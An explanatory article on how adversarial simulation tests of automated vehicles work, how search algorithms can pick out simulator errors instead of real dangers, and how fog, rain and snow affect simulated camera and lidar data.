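# How well simulated adversarial tests of automated vehicles represent real weather, light, roads and pedestrians

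## How simulated stimuli are used to test automated vehicles

Developers test automated vehicles in simulation by running the driving software in a computer model of the road, traffic and weather to judge how a real vehicle would behave. In adversarial tests, an algorithm controls part of the model, such as the density of the fog or a pedestrian's movements, and changes it until the software fails. Developers use these tests to find faults before a vehicle reaches public roads, and regulators now accept simulation as part of the evidence that a vehicle is safe. The usefulness of the results depends on whether simulated fog, sunlight, road surfaces and pedestrians affect the software as real ones would.

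### One test, from scene to verdict

In a scenario from *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car starts 35 metres from a crosswalk, travelling at 11.7 metres per second (about 42 km/h). A pedestrian stands 4 metres from the centre of the car's lane and starts to cross at 1.5 metres per second. The car should come to a safe stop before the crosswalk. If neither changes speed, the pedestrian reaches the middle of the lane after 2.7 seconds and the car reaches the crosswalk after 3.0 seconds. The original scenario has no weather, but a tester could add thick fog.

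The simulator stores the true state of the scene, including the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian and the density of the fog. A sensor model uses this state to compute the image that the car's camera would record and the distances that its lidar would measure by timing reflected laser pulses. In the camera image, the pedestrian is a pale shape with little contrast. Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects, such as "pedestrian, 24 metres ahead, walking left". Planning software uses the list to compute a path and a speed, in this case to stop before the crosswalk. Control software converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, and a vehicle model calculates how the car responds. The simulator then advances the scene by a fraction of a second and the cycle repeats. When the run ends, a rule that the tester wrote in advance determines the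 result, for example "fail" if the car touched the pedestrian and "pass" otherwise.

Engineers call this sequence the sense-plan-act chain. Fog that delays sensing also delays braking. If the car takes half a second to get from image to braking, and then slows at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 17 metres to stop. The perception software must therefore detect the pedestrian within the first 1.5 seconds of the run. If fog delays detection until one second after that, the car has less than 6 metres left and covers them before the brakes take hold.

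### Why testers simulate rare dangers

Dense fog and pedestrians who step out without looking are both rare on most roads, and they coincide even more rarely. If an event happens on average once in a hundred million miles, a fleet must drive about three hundred million miles without one to establish, with 95 per cent confidence, that its own rate is no worse. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) put the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which the fleets of that time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive. They concluded that developers would therefore need new methods of testing. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, that a change to the software can also require fresh evidence.

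On a test track, a dummy can take the pedestrian's place. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, prescribes a test in which a pedestrian target crosses the lane at 5 km/h. But few tracks can produce fog of a chosen density on demand. A simulator can repeat the same crossing thousands of times with small changes, on many computers at once, without injuring anyone. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers will have to demonstrate the safety of their systems through simulation as well as track tests and road trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and their virtual tools will have to meet credibility criteria.

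A simulator is a program that imitates some part of driving over time. *Choose Your Simulator Wisely* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) sorts simulators into five groups: traffic flow, vehicle dynamics, sensor data, driving policy, and comprehensive simulators, which combine several of these functions. A traffic-flow simulator could not run the foggy crossing, because it produces no camera images. A scenario is the situation that the simulator plays out: the road, the conditions, the other road users and what they do over time. The system under test is the driving software or vehicle whose behaviour the test examines.

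Tests also differ in whether the system's actions affect what it senses next. In an open-loop test, the software receives a fixed stream of input, such as a recording of a drive through fog, and its commands have no effect on that stream. UN Regulation No 171, which covers driver assistance systems, defines open loop by this lack of feedback. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change its later sensor input. If the car brakes, for example, the pedestrian appears to grow more slowly in the following images. This difference can change a test's result in either direction. In a closed loop, a car may miss a pedestrian for two frames and still have room to stop, but a slight steering error early in a run may carry it to a place that no recording covers.

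The adversary is the algorithm that tries to make the system under test fail by changing the scene, the sensor signal, the perceived objects or the control commands. These changes are called disturbances. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. At every time step, their adversary sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. It uses the outcomes of earlier runs to search for a likely collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) adds road friction and the paths of other cars to what an adversary could control, and Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* adds the weather.

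### Where the fog enters

An adversary can insert a disturbance into the scene, the sensor signal, the perception output or the control command. The insertion point determines what a test of "fog" contains. The water droplets in real fog scatter light on its way to the car. Fog dims distant objects more than near ones, affects the camera and the lidar at the same time, and obscures an object less as the car approaches. A simulated disturbance that stands in for fog may reproduce all of these effects or hardly any.

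The most direct method is to put fog into the 3D scene and let the sensor models compute its effects, so that the pedestrian emerges gradually, as on a real road. This works only for sensors whose models respond to the fog. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) reports that CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, does not accurately simulate fog's effect on lidar measurements. In simulated fog, a car that combines camera and lidar could therefore keep detecting the pedestrian with a lidar signal that real fog would have weakened. Other weather settings have similar limits. According to the documentation of Scenic, a language for describing simulated scenes, CARLA's wind setting does not affect the physics of the car, and its rain and puddle settings affect only the colour camera, so increasing the rain does not make the road slippery.

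Testers can also add fog by filtering the sensor signal. A program lightens a finished camera image, simulated or real, and reduces its contrast. Many researchers use the common corruptions, a standard set of image filters (noise, blur, fog, snow, brightness and others), each at several levels of severity. Filters take little effort to apply and work on ordinary photographs, so the tester does not have to build a virtual world. But a filter without distance information cannot make distant parts of the road foggier than near ones, and a filter on the camera image does not change the lidar data.

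A test applied at the perception output simulates only the presumed effect of fog, such as a pedestrian missing from the object list. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) write the true world as *W* and the world that the software perceives as *W* + *E*, where *E* is the perception error. The driving policy, the part of the software that decides how to respond, acts on *W* + *E*. A simulator already contains *W*, so a statistical model of *E* can replace both the sensors and the perception software. Such a model can shift an object's position or remove the object from the list, as *CoPEM* (2022) describes. The adversary of Koren and colleagues works the same way. Their paper calls the disturbance sensor noise, but the noise is applied to perceived objects, because the simulated sensors output positions and velocities directly, without any image or laser signal.

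Piazzoni and colleagues attribute to Innes and coauthors the view that photorealistic images are unnecessary as long as the driving policy receives perception errors with the same distribution as real ones. The argument is sound, but the condition is hard to meet. Somebody has to measure how often real fog hides a pedestrian from the particular perception software being tested, at what distance and for how long, since one long gap in detection is more dangerous than several short ones. The approach also requires a list of detected objects from which the test can delete the pedestrian. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) distinguishes modular driving software, which has separate perception, planning and control components, from end-to-end software, in which a neural network maps camera images directly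 to steering, throttle and braking. End-to-end software of this kind has no object list to edit.

The last injection point is the control command. *AVFI* (2019) describes a tool that inserts a delay between the output of a driving network and its execution by the simulated car. At 15 frames per second, a delay of 30 frames lasts 2 seconds. In the crossing above, the car would travel 23 of its 35 metres during that delay and could no longer stop in time. *AVFI* uses the delay to represent timing faults, and it suits that purpose. It is a crude substitute for fog, because fog does not slow the brakes. A late brake command imitates only the effect of a late detection, and the tester has to get the length of the delay from another source.

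### Fidelity, validity and two kinds of error

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated execution and the corresponding real one. Some of this difference is harmless. A building of the wrong colour behind the crosswalk may not affect how the car behaves, but a small error in the pedestrian's contrast may determine whether it brakes. Fidelity, which is how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of the real thing, is therefore different from validity, which is whether a simulated result supports a stated conclusion about the real vehicle.

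The validity of a simulated stimulus depends on the purpose of the test as well as on fidelity. A foggy image can match a photograph closely and still be useless for testing a car that depends on lidar. Deleting the pedestrian from the object list has almost no fidelity to fog, yet it can be a valid way to test whether the car still stops if its perception fails for one second. The European Commission's regulation similarly defines validation by how accurately a model represents the world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the tool". A proposed amendment to the new UN rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers document the scope and identify the limitations of each set of simulation tools.

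Lambertenghi and colleagues name two ways in which the reality gap can make a test result wrong. A false alarm is a failure that occurs in simulation but not in reality. Engineers then waste time on a defect of the simulator, and their fix can make the car more dangerous. If they make it brake more readily, for example, drivers behind may run into it. False confidence is a pass in simulation where the real vehicle would fail, which endangers people in the road. The same simulator can produce both errors. Its image filter might cause false alarms by hiding pedestrians that a real camera would still record, while its lidar model might cause false confidence by leaving out the effect of fog.

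How much these errors matter depends on what the tester wants to learn. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks. Let *x* be the sequence of disturbances in one run, *f*(*x*) the resulting course of events, and ψ the safety requirement, such as "the car never touches the pedestrian".

- Falsification looks for any *x* for which *f*(*x*) violates ψ.
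- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the violating *x* with the highest probability *p*(*x*).
- Failure probability estimation asks how often *f*(*x*) violates ψ when the disturbances occur with their real frequencies.

The first task does not use *p*(*x*). If the adversary finds a collision, the team can rebuild the situation on a track and see whether it happens there, even if the simulator misrepresents how common fog is. The third task needs the right frequencies and also correct verdicts across the whole range of runs. Suppose a real car would hit a pedestrian in one crossing out of a million, and the simulator reproduces this failure but also produces a false alarm in one crossing out of a hundred thousand. A million simulated crossings will then produce about eleven collisions, ten of them false, so the estimated crash rate will be eleven times too high. The collisions are still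 quite a good list of candidate failures, because the team can afford eleven track tests and one of them will expose a real defect.

The same reasoning does not apply when a search finds nothing. If the lidar model leaves out fog, the search cannot find failures caused by fog's effect on the lidar, so a search that finds no failures provides little evidence about the real car.

### Putting real parts into the test

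Testers can also narrow the reality gap by replacing some simulation models with physical equipment. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco divide the gap into a perception gap, between simulated and real sensing, and an actuation gap, between simulated and real vehicle motion.

Software-in-the-loop testing connects the driving software to a fully simulated vehicle and world. In a fog test, for example, models produce both the foggy image and the car's response to the brakes, so an error in either model can change the test result.

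In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical vehicle moves while its driving software receives simulated sensor input. The real brakes and tyres narrow the gap between simulated and real actuation, but fog and pedestrians exist only in the simulated input.

Mixed-reality testing adds virtual objects to the live sensor data of a physical vehicle, so that a virtual pedestrian can cross a real road in real daylight. The sensor noise and background are real, but on a foggy road the fog between the sensors and the virtual pedestrian must still be simulated.

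## How a learned adversary finds failures, and how it can exploit simulator errors

In all of these set-ups, an algorithm has to choose the disturbances. Choosing them at random finds few failures, because a good driving system rarely fails. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a scene where another vehicle cuts in ahead of it. In 2,000 simulations with random errors in the perceived position of that vehicle, the truck never hit it. A learned adversary, which used the results of earlier runs to choose the errors, caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. This percentage does not estimate how often the truck would crash on the road, because the adversary picks rare errors far more often than they occur. Such a search can also find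 places where the simulator is wrong.

### Adaptive stress testing

The truck's adversary used adaptive stress testing, which treats the simulation as a Markov decision process. At each step of such a process, an agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent here is the adversary, its actions are the disturbances, and the car is part of the environment. Ritchie Lee and coauthors first used the method on software that prevents mid-air collisions. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer set out its general form in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020).

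At each time step, the adversary picks a disturbance *a*, such as a change in a pedestrian's acceleration, a sensor error or a delayed brake command. The simulator applies it and lets the car respond. It then returns the probability of the disturbance and reports whether the new state counts as a failure. In its usual form, the reward for the step has three cases:

- 0, if the run has reached a failure;
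- −α − β*d*, if the run has ended without one, where α is a large penalty and *d* is a distance, such as the gap between car and pedestrian;
- log *p*(*a*), at every other step, where *p*(*a*) is the probability of the disturbance in the current state.

The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so unlikely disturbances reduce the adversary's reward more. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, and that product is the model's probability for the whole sequence. The failure run with the highest total reward is therefore the most probable one. The distance term guides the search before it has found any collision, because a near miss scores better than a wide one. A reinforcement-learning algorithm runs the simulation many times and learns by trial and error which actions raise the total reward.

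The penalty α has to be large enough for even an improbable collision to score higher than a run without one. When Warner and colleagues raised α from 500 to 10,000, the share of training runs that produced collisions rose from 45 to 96 per cent, but the disturbances became much less probable.

In their crosswalk test, Koren and colleagues replaced the probability with the Mahalanobis distance *M*, which measures how far a disturbance lies from the expected one in units of standard deviation. For a disturbance with independent components *a*ᵢ, expected values μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ,

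*M* = √( Σ (*a*ᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ² ).

If disturbances follow a normal distribution, log *p*(*a*) equals a constant minus *M*²/2, so the two measures rank single disturbances in the same order but can rank whole runs differently. The reward in the crosswalk test was −log(1 + *M*), which falls much more slowly than −*M*²/2 as *M* grows. Over ten time steps, the total penalty under this reward is 2.4 for a single disturbance of 10 standard deviations and 6.9 for ten disturbances of 1 standard deviation. Under the normal distribution, the penalties are 50 and 5. The substitute reward can thus lead the adversary to a violent disturbance that is almost impossible under the probability model.

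The search exposed a real weakness in the car's driving model, which ignored any pedestrian who had not yet stepped into the road. The probability of the resulting collisions, however, depends on the likelihood model. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrian accelerations and sensor errors follow normal distributions centred on zero, with no correlation between the components, and they set the spreads by hand. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since the average pedestrian in the model keeps a constant velocity regardless of where the car is.

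The model also treats the disturbances at successive time steps as independent, which describes weather poorly. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten and the misses are independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is one in ten billion. In real fog, one miss makes the next more likely, so long gaps in detection can be far more common. An adversary that uses the independent model will avoid long gaps as too improbable, even though they matter most for braking.

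Warner and colleagues did not measure the errors of a real sensor either. They used a normal distribution whose standard deviation along the road is 1 metre plus 2 per cent of the distance to the other vehicle, and treated this as a requirement for the truck's sensors. They argue that a sensor meeting this requirement should be at least as safe as the simulation indicates. This follows only if the requirement limits how long errors persist as well as how large they are. A steady error of half a metre to the left could mislead a planner more than a larger error that changes sign at every step. They did not examine the gap between simulation and reality.

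In principle, the probability of the most probable failure is an upper bound on that of any other single failure, though not on their sum. In practice, the search can get stuck on a less probable failure. Warner and colleagues compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling, which generates many sequences of errors, keeps the 30 per cent that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains a generative model on those and repeats. Failure sampling produced collisions in only 3.1 per cent of 300 runs, but their average log-probability was −1,491, against −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. Although adaptive stress testing is designed to find the most probable failure, it found much less probable ones and tended to repeat a single pattern. Four of the nine collisions from failure sampling were not the planner's fault, because the truck's brakes could not have prevented them.

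### Searches that set limits instead of probabilities

Many adversaries work without a probability for each disturbance. The tester sets limits, and the search treats everything inside them as equally acceptable.

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) started from recorded traffic and changed the paths of up to five nearby road users. It used black-box optimisation, which uses only the score of each attempt, not the driving software's internals. A simple model of steering and acceleration excludes motions that no vehicle could make. The new paths must also avoid other road users and the course the recorded car took, so at least one safe way through the scene remains, which guards against crashes that no driver could have avoided.

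Moving a van also changes what the lidar would have measured. *AdvSim* therefore replaces the van's laser points in the recording with simulated background. It then adds simulated points for the van in its new position and removes the real points that the van would now hide. The score rises when the software plans a path that leads to a collision, breaks a traffic rule, is uncomfortable or differs from the human driver's. The search generated more than 4,000 scenarios. The recorded car keeps its original course during each search, so the test is open-loop.

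*ADV3D* (2023), a follow-up from the self-driving company Waabi, used a closed-loop search and let the adversary change the shape of the vehicle ahead. The shapes come from a compact numerical description learned from computer models of real vehicles, and the search keeps each number within the range those models cover. But a combination of permitted values can describe a vehicle that nobody builds. On 100 recorded stretches of highway, shapes from the closed-loop search lowered one system's average precision, a standard detection score, from 88.2 to 80.1 per cent. With shapes from an open-loop search, the score was 88.3 per cent, so an adversary that ignores feedback may miss much of the danger.

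In *ANTI-CARLA* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022), the adversary sets cloud, rain, time of day, traffic density and sensor faults such as a blocked camera. The tester specifies a range for each setting and a limit on how fast it may change. After each simulated drive, the framework adds up weighted violations, such as leaving the lane or running a red light, and some of its search methods use past totals to pick the next conditions. The paper tested Learning by Cheating, a camera-based driving network that had a perfect score on the original CARLA benchmark. The search still found several conditions in which the network failed.

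The sample specification gives each weather setting its own range and has no rule connecting them, so the search can combine the heaviest rain with a clear sky. CARLA's rain doesn't change the road's grip, so the search can find vision failures caused by rain but not braking failures caused by a wet road.

An adversary can also alter the list of detected objects directly, without simulating a physical cause. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023), it can shift or rotate a detected vehicle, or remove it from the list. A perception score, the kind of benchmark figure developers use to compare detectors, keeps these errors plausible. The search looks for the highest score at which the planner still breaks a driving rule. It first hides one vehicle for the whole run. If that causes a collision, it reduces the time the vehicle is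 hidden, step by step, to the shortest period that still causes one. It then restores more detections at random, with small errors added.

The search found such errors for two planners across five driving scenarios. However, a high perception score is weak evidence that an error is likely, because the benchmark averages over many objects and moments, and a brief gap barely lowers the score even if it comes at the worst time. The failures were also isolated among the planner's possible inputs, which suggests that a slightly different error would often do no harm.

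Errors learned from a detector would be a firmer basis. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network to imitate a lidar detector. The network uses an object's position, speed, size and degree of occlusion to predict whether the detector would report the object and with what position error. This reduced computing time by a factor of 20. But the network learned from simulated lidar data, so it inherits any errors in the simulator's laser model. It also makes predictions only for objects that exist, so an adversary that uses it cannot find cases where a car brakes for an object that isn't there.

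Later methods mostly improve the search. *Dynasto* (2026) combines a learned adversary, which controls how other road users move, with an evolutionary search over the starting conditions. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) forecasts near misses and searches around the riskiest moments. It raised the failure rate by about 129 per cent compared with random testing and by 38 per cent compared with an earlier failure-prediction method. Finding more failures per hour is useful only if the failures are real, and Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, judged that most methods of the time could not produce scenarios that were both dangerous and realistic.

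### Why search selects simulator errors

Suppose each test case has a true danger *D*, meaning how close the real vehicle would come to failing. The simulator gives the case a score *S* = *D* + *E*, where *E* is the simulator's error. The error may average zero across all cases, but the adversary searches for the highest *S*, and a case can score high because of real danger, a large positive error, or both.

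Suppose, for example, that *D* and *E* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and that the adversary chooses the worst of 1,000 independent cases. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The highest of 1,000 normal values lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen case has an expected score of about 3.6. Error contributes one fifth of the variance (0.25/1.25) and therefore one fifth of this expected score, or about 0.7.

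| Standard deviation of simulator error | Expected score of the chosen case | Part that is true danger | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

As the simulator gets worse, the chosen case looks more dangerous but is actually less dangerous. When the error has a standard deviation of 1, half of the expected score is error. A longer search does not remove the error. If the adversary picks from a million cases and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected score rises to 5.4, of which 1.1 is error.

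Assuming normally distributed errors also understates the problem, because software faults tend to be rare and large. Suppose the simulator is perfect except in one case out of a thousand, where a fault adds 5 to the score. The average error is only 0.005, but a search through 1,000 cases will return a faulty one about six times out of ten, and the true danger of that case will usually be ordinary. A simulator can therefore pass a check on average accuracy and still mislead an adversary most of the time.

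The same effect occurs when robots learn to succeed in a simulator. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it simulation optimisation bias. They show that the best simulated result overstates real performance on average, even if the simulator's errors are unbiased. The same reasoning applies to an adversary that searches for the most dangerous case. The highest score in the search is always at least as high as the score of the truly worst case. If the errors are unbiased, that case's score equals its true danger on average, so the expected highest score is at least as high as the true danger of the worst case. It is higher whenever errors sometimes give another case a higher score.

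Random testing has the same problem if engineers examine only the failures, since those are also the cases with high scores. A learned adversary makes it worse. Once a disturbance has hit a flaw in the simulator, the reward steers later runs towards it, and hundreds of reported failures can come from the same flaw. In *AdvSim*, the adversary controls where the simulated laser points go. It could settle on positions where errors in those points make the detector fail, as well as on positions where a real van would be hard to detect.

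*DriveFuzz* (2022), a tool that randomly mutates driving scenarios and keeps the ones that make a car drive badly, found 33 new bugs in driving systems and in the simulator. The paper presents this as support for high-fidelity simulation. The simulator bugs also show that a search for bad driving can find faults in the simulator instead of the driving system.

Selection also causes false confidence. If the simulator understates the danger of a case, for example because its lidar model omits fog, the case scores low and the adversary uses its remaining runs on other cases.

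### Remedies and their limits

A likelihood penalty keeps the adversary close to conditions that are common under the model, where a developer is more likely to have checked the simulator. But the penalty applies to the disturbance, while the error may lie in the simulator's response to it. Light drizzle, for example, is common but could still trigger a fault in how the simulator draws wet roads. A disturbance can also be likely under the model but unlikely in reality, for example when the model treats correlated sensor errors as independent. Koren and colleagues list accurate models of everyone in the scene among the requirements of adaptive stress testing, but the method itself cannot supply them.

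Muratore and colleagues' remedy is to vary the simulator's physical parameters, such as masses and friction, and optimise the average result over many variants. The expected bias shrinks as the number of variants grows. An adversary could likewise look for disturbances that cause failure across many plausible values of friction or fog density. This addresses uncertainty about the simulator's parameters, but not effects missing from the simulator.

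Another remedy is to require that a failure occur in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes MultiSim, a tool that searches for roads on which lane-keeping software leaves its lane. It runs each road in two simulators and favours roads that produce large, similar deviations in both. The researchers then re-ran selected failures five times in a third simulator and called a failure valid only if it occurred every time. About 70 per cent of MultiSim's failures were valid by this standard, compared with 47 per cent of those from a search in one simulator. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since failures from one simulator had to recur in two others and MultiSim's in only one.

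The gain also varied with the software and the simulators. One pair of simulators gave validity rates of 98 and 99 per cent for two of the three lane-keeping systems, but only about 25 per cent for the third.

In this study, "valid" means that the simulators agree, but they can agree because they share a flaw. Two of the three, Udacity and Donkey, run on the same game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. All three showed the same asphalt road in sunny weather, so their agreement could not expose an error in simulated fog or glare. In the earlier illustration, suppose each simulator's error has a standard deviation of 1 and half of its variance comes from flaws that all simulators share. Averaging the scores of three simulators then lowers the share of error in the chosen case from 50 to 40 per cent, and adding more simulators cannot bring it below a third.

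Testers can also re-run failures from a fast, simple simulator in a slower, more detailed one. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measured how many recur. For the driving system Autoware Mini, for example, the simple simulator supplied the true positions of obstacles and a basic model of the car's motion, while CARLA supplied simulated lidar and more detailed physics. Across 592 scenarios, the simple and detailed simulators produced the same result in 62 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the driving system, and nearly all of these matches were passes. Of the failures in the simple simulators, only 6.5 per cent recurred in the detailed one for one driving system and 9.3 per cent for the other. Of the failures in the detailed simulators, only 11.3 per cent and 25.4 per cent, respectively, also occurred in the simple ones.

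Re-running failures thus removes many false alarms, but it cannot find failures that the first simulator missed. To reduce this problem, SimFusion predicts whether the two simulators will agree on each scenario. It runs the scenario in the simple simulator if agreement looks likely and in the detailed one otherwise. In the same computing time, it found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator. Its predictions are sometimes wrong. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had been run only in the simple simulator and had passed, and re-ran them in the detailed one. There, 20 per cent of those with a pedestrian crossing and 16 per cent of those on a highway failed. The experiment also relies on the detailed simulator to confirm failures, so if CARLA misrepresents lidar in fog, a failure that depends on that error will still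 be confirmed.

An adversary that finds simulator errors can also help to repair the simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) trains a simulator against a critic, a second model that searches for the situations where the simulator is most wrong. In one demonstration, an agent must steer through a narrow gap in a wall in complex wind. The first version of the simulator, trained on random movements, is inaccurate at the gap. The critic identifies that region, and further training there corrects the error. The method needs new observations from the true environment in the regions the critic identifies. Another program supplies them in the demonstration, but for an automated vehicle they would have to come from a real road or a test track, in the dangerous situations that simulation is meant to keep people out of.

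## Fog, rain and snow

An adversary that controls the weather can exploit any difference between simulated and real fog, rain or snow. Fog is the easiest to check, because one short formula describes most of its effect on a camera and a similar one describes how it weakens lidar signals. Rain and snow also wet the road, cover the sensors and cause false lidar returns. Common simulators leave out much of this.

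### Fog in a camera image

Fog is a cloud of water droplets that scatter light. Let *I* be the brightness along a camera's line of sight after light from an object has travelled a distance *s* through the fog. In the next short stretch d*s*, droplets scatter a fraction β d*s* of this light away from the camera. They also scatter daylight towards it. In very thick fog the losses and gains balance, and the camera sees only the brightness of the fog itself, *A*. The daylight gained in each stretch must therefore be β*A* d*s*, which gives

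d*I*/d*s* = β(*A* − *I*).

If the object has brightness *J* in clear air and lies at distance *d*, the solution is

*I* = *J*·*t* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−β*d*).

Here *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and β measures how dense the fog is. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, apply this formula to every pixel of a clear image in Clear2Fog, their program for adding fog to camera and lidar data.

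Fog reduces the difference between the object's brightness and the fog's own from *J* − *A* to (*J* − *A*)*t*, so the object keeps a fraction *t* of its contrast. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which *t* falls to 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, visibility is about 3/β. At a visibility of 50 metres, β is about 0.06 per metre, and an object 30 metres away keeps exp(−1.8), or about 17 per cent, of its contrast.

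In the foggy crossing described earlier, the car starts 35 metres from the crosswalk and has to detect the pedestrian by the time it is about 17 metres away. At 50 metres' visibility, the pedestrian's contrast rises from 12 to 36 per cent as the car covers that distance. A uniform image filter does not reproduce this change. A filter that leaves 17 per cent of the contrast is right only for objects 30 metres away. It leaves a pedestrian at 10 metres with 17 per cent instead of 55, so the test can show a failure that real fog would not cause. It also leaves a stopped truck at 60 metres with 17 per cent instead of 3, so the car can pass a test that it would fail in real fog.

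The formula needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows. A simulator can supply this, but a photograph doesn't record it, so Clear2Fog estimates it with Depth Pro, a neural network that works from a single image. On road images from KITTI, a driving dataset, Depth Pro's estimate was within 25 per cent of the true distance for 81 per cent of pixels. At 50 metres' visibility, a 25 per cent error in the distance to an object 30 metres away changes its contrast from 17 per cent to either 26 or 11 per cent. Mohamed and Huang also tried a network that fills the gaps between lidar measurements. It was more accurate nearby, but in one scene it estimated that the sky was 40 to 50 metres away, so the program would have added too little fog there.

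The formula assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and evenly lit by daylight. Real fog is often patchy, and at night headlights and street lamps make some parts of it much brighter than others.

### Fog in lidar data

Lidar light crosses the fog twice, on the way to the object and on the way back. If fog weakens the laser beam at a rate α per metre, the return from an object at distance *R* falls to exp(−2α*R*) of its strength in clear air. Fog weakens visible light and the near-infrared light used by most automotive lidars to a similar degree, because its droplets are usually larger than either wavelength. Clear2Fog therefore sets α to 3 divided by the visibility for both the camera and the lidar. On this assumption, when visibility is 50 metres, the return from an object at 30 metres falls to exp(−3.6), or about 3 per cent, of its strength in clear air.

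| Distance to object | Camera contrast that remains | Lidar return that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 17 m | 36% | 13% |
| 30 m | 17% | 3% |
| 35 m | 12% | 1.5% |
| 60 m | 3% | 0.07% |

*Calculated for a visibility of 50 metres (α = β = 0.06 per metre).*

A lidar records a point only if the light returning from a surface is stronger than a threshold. At 30 metres in this fog, it detects a surface only if the return in clear air would be at least 37 times that threshold. It may therefore detect a reflective road sign but miss a dark coat.

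Droplets also reflect some laser light straight back to the sensor. Clear2Fog models this backscatter with a method by Hahner and coauthors, which adds up the light returned by all the droplets along the beam. If the strongest return from the fog exceeds the weakened return from the object, the program moves the point to where the fog's return peaks, usually close to the sensor. Otherwise the point stays where it is, with a lower intensity. Fog therefore removes distant points and creates false ones near the car.

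A cruder method deletes a fixed share of lidar points at random. If a pedestrian at 30 metres produces 40 points in clear air, deleting half at random leaves 20 spread over the whole body, and a detector may still recognise the shape. In real fog, the only points left might be those on a reflective strip. At 5 metres, random deletion exaggerates the effect of fog. It still removes half of the points, while real fog leaves 55 per cent of each return's strength and probably removes few points.

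Clear2Fog calculates fog's effects on the camera and the lidar from a single visibility value, so an adversary that uses it cannot combine dense fog for the camera with clear air for the lidar.

### What rain and snow add

Raindrops are much larger than fog droplets and much further apart, and they weaken light less. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) calculates this weakening with the formula α = 1.45*r*^0.64, where *r* is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. The paper gives no unit for α, but the result is plausible only if it is per kilometre. At 30 mm/h, α is then about 12.8 per kilometre, which leaves 46 per cent of the lidar return from an object at 30 metres. Fog with a visibility of about 235 metres would have the same effect. By this estimate, heavy rain weakens lidar about as much as light fog does,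 so a simulator that models only this loss misses most of what makes rain difficult.

In a camera image, falling raindrops appear as streaks that change from frame to frame. A drop on the lens or windscreen blurs or distorts the same part of the image until wind or a wiper removes it, so it can hide a pedestrian for many frames in a row. A wet road also reflects headlights and vehicles, and a detector may mistake these reflections for real objects.

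Lidar registers false returns when its beam hits raindrops or snowflakes. A wet road reflects much of the beam away from the sensor, so points on the ground disappear. Anand and colleagues also describe weaker returns from wet metal poles and traffic signs. Tyre spray forms a cloud behind a moving vehicle and can look like a solid object. Snow settles on sensors, roads and parked cars, and it changes the cars' shape and colour.

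Separate models exist for several of these effects, including spray and the ground points that a lidar loses in wet conditions (Anand and colleagues), but common test tools include only some of them. The common corruptions contain filters for fog, snow and frost but none for rain. CARLA's rain, as noted earlier, affects only the colour camera. *Adver-City* (Karvat and Givigi, 2024) used CARLA to produce 110 scenarios in clear weather, glare, fog and three kinds of rain, by day and by night. It reports that the images and lidar data in SCOPE, another CARLA dataset, were altered after simulation to make the weather more realistic. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing benchmarks leave out snow-covered cars and ice, water and snow on the sensors.

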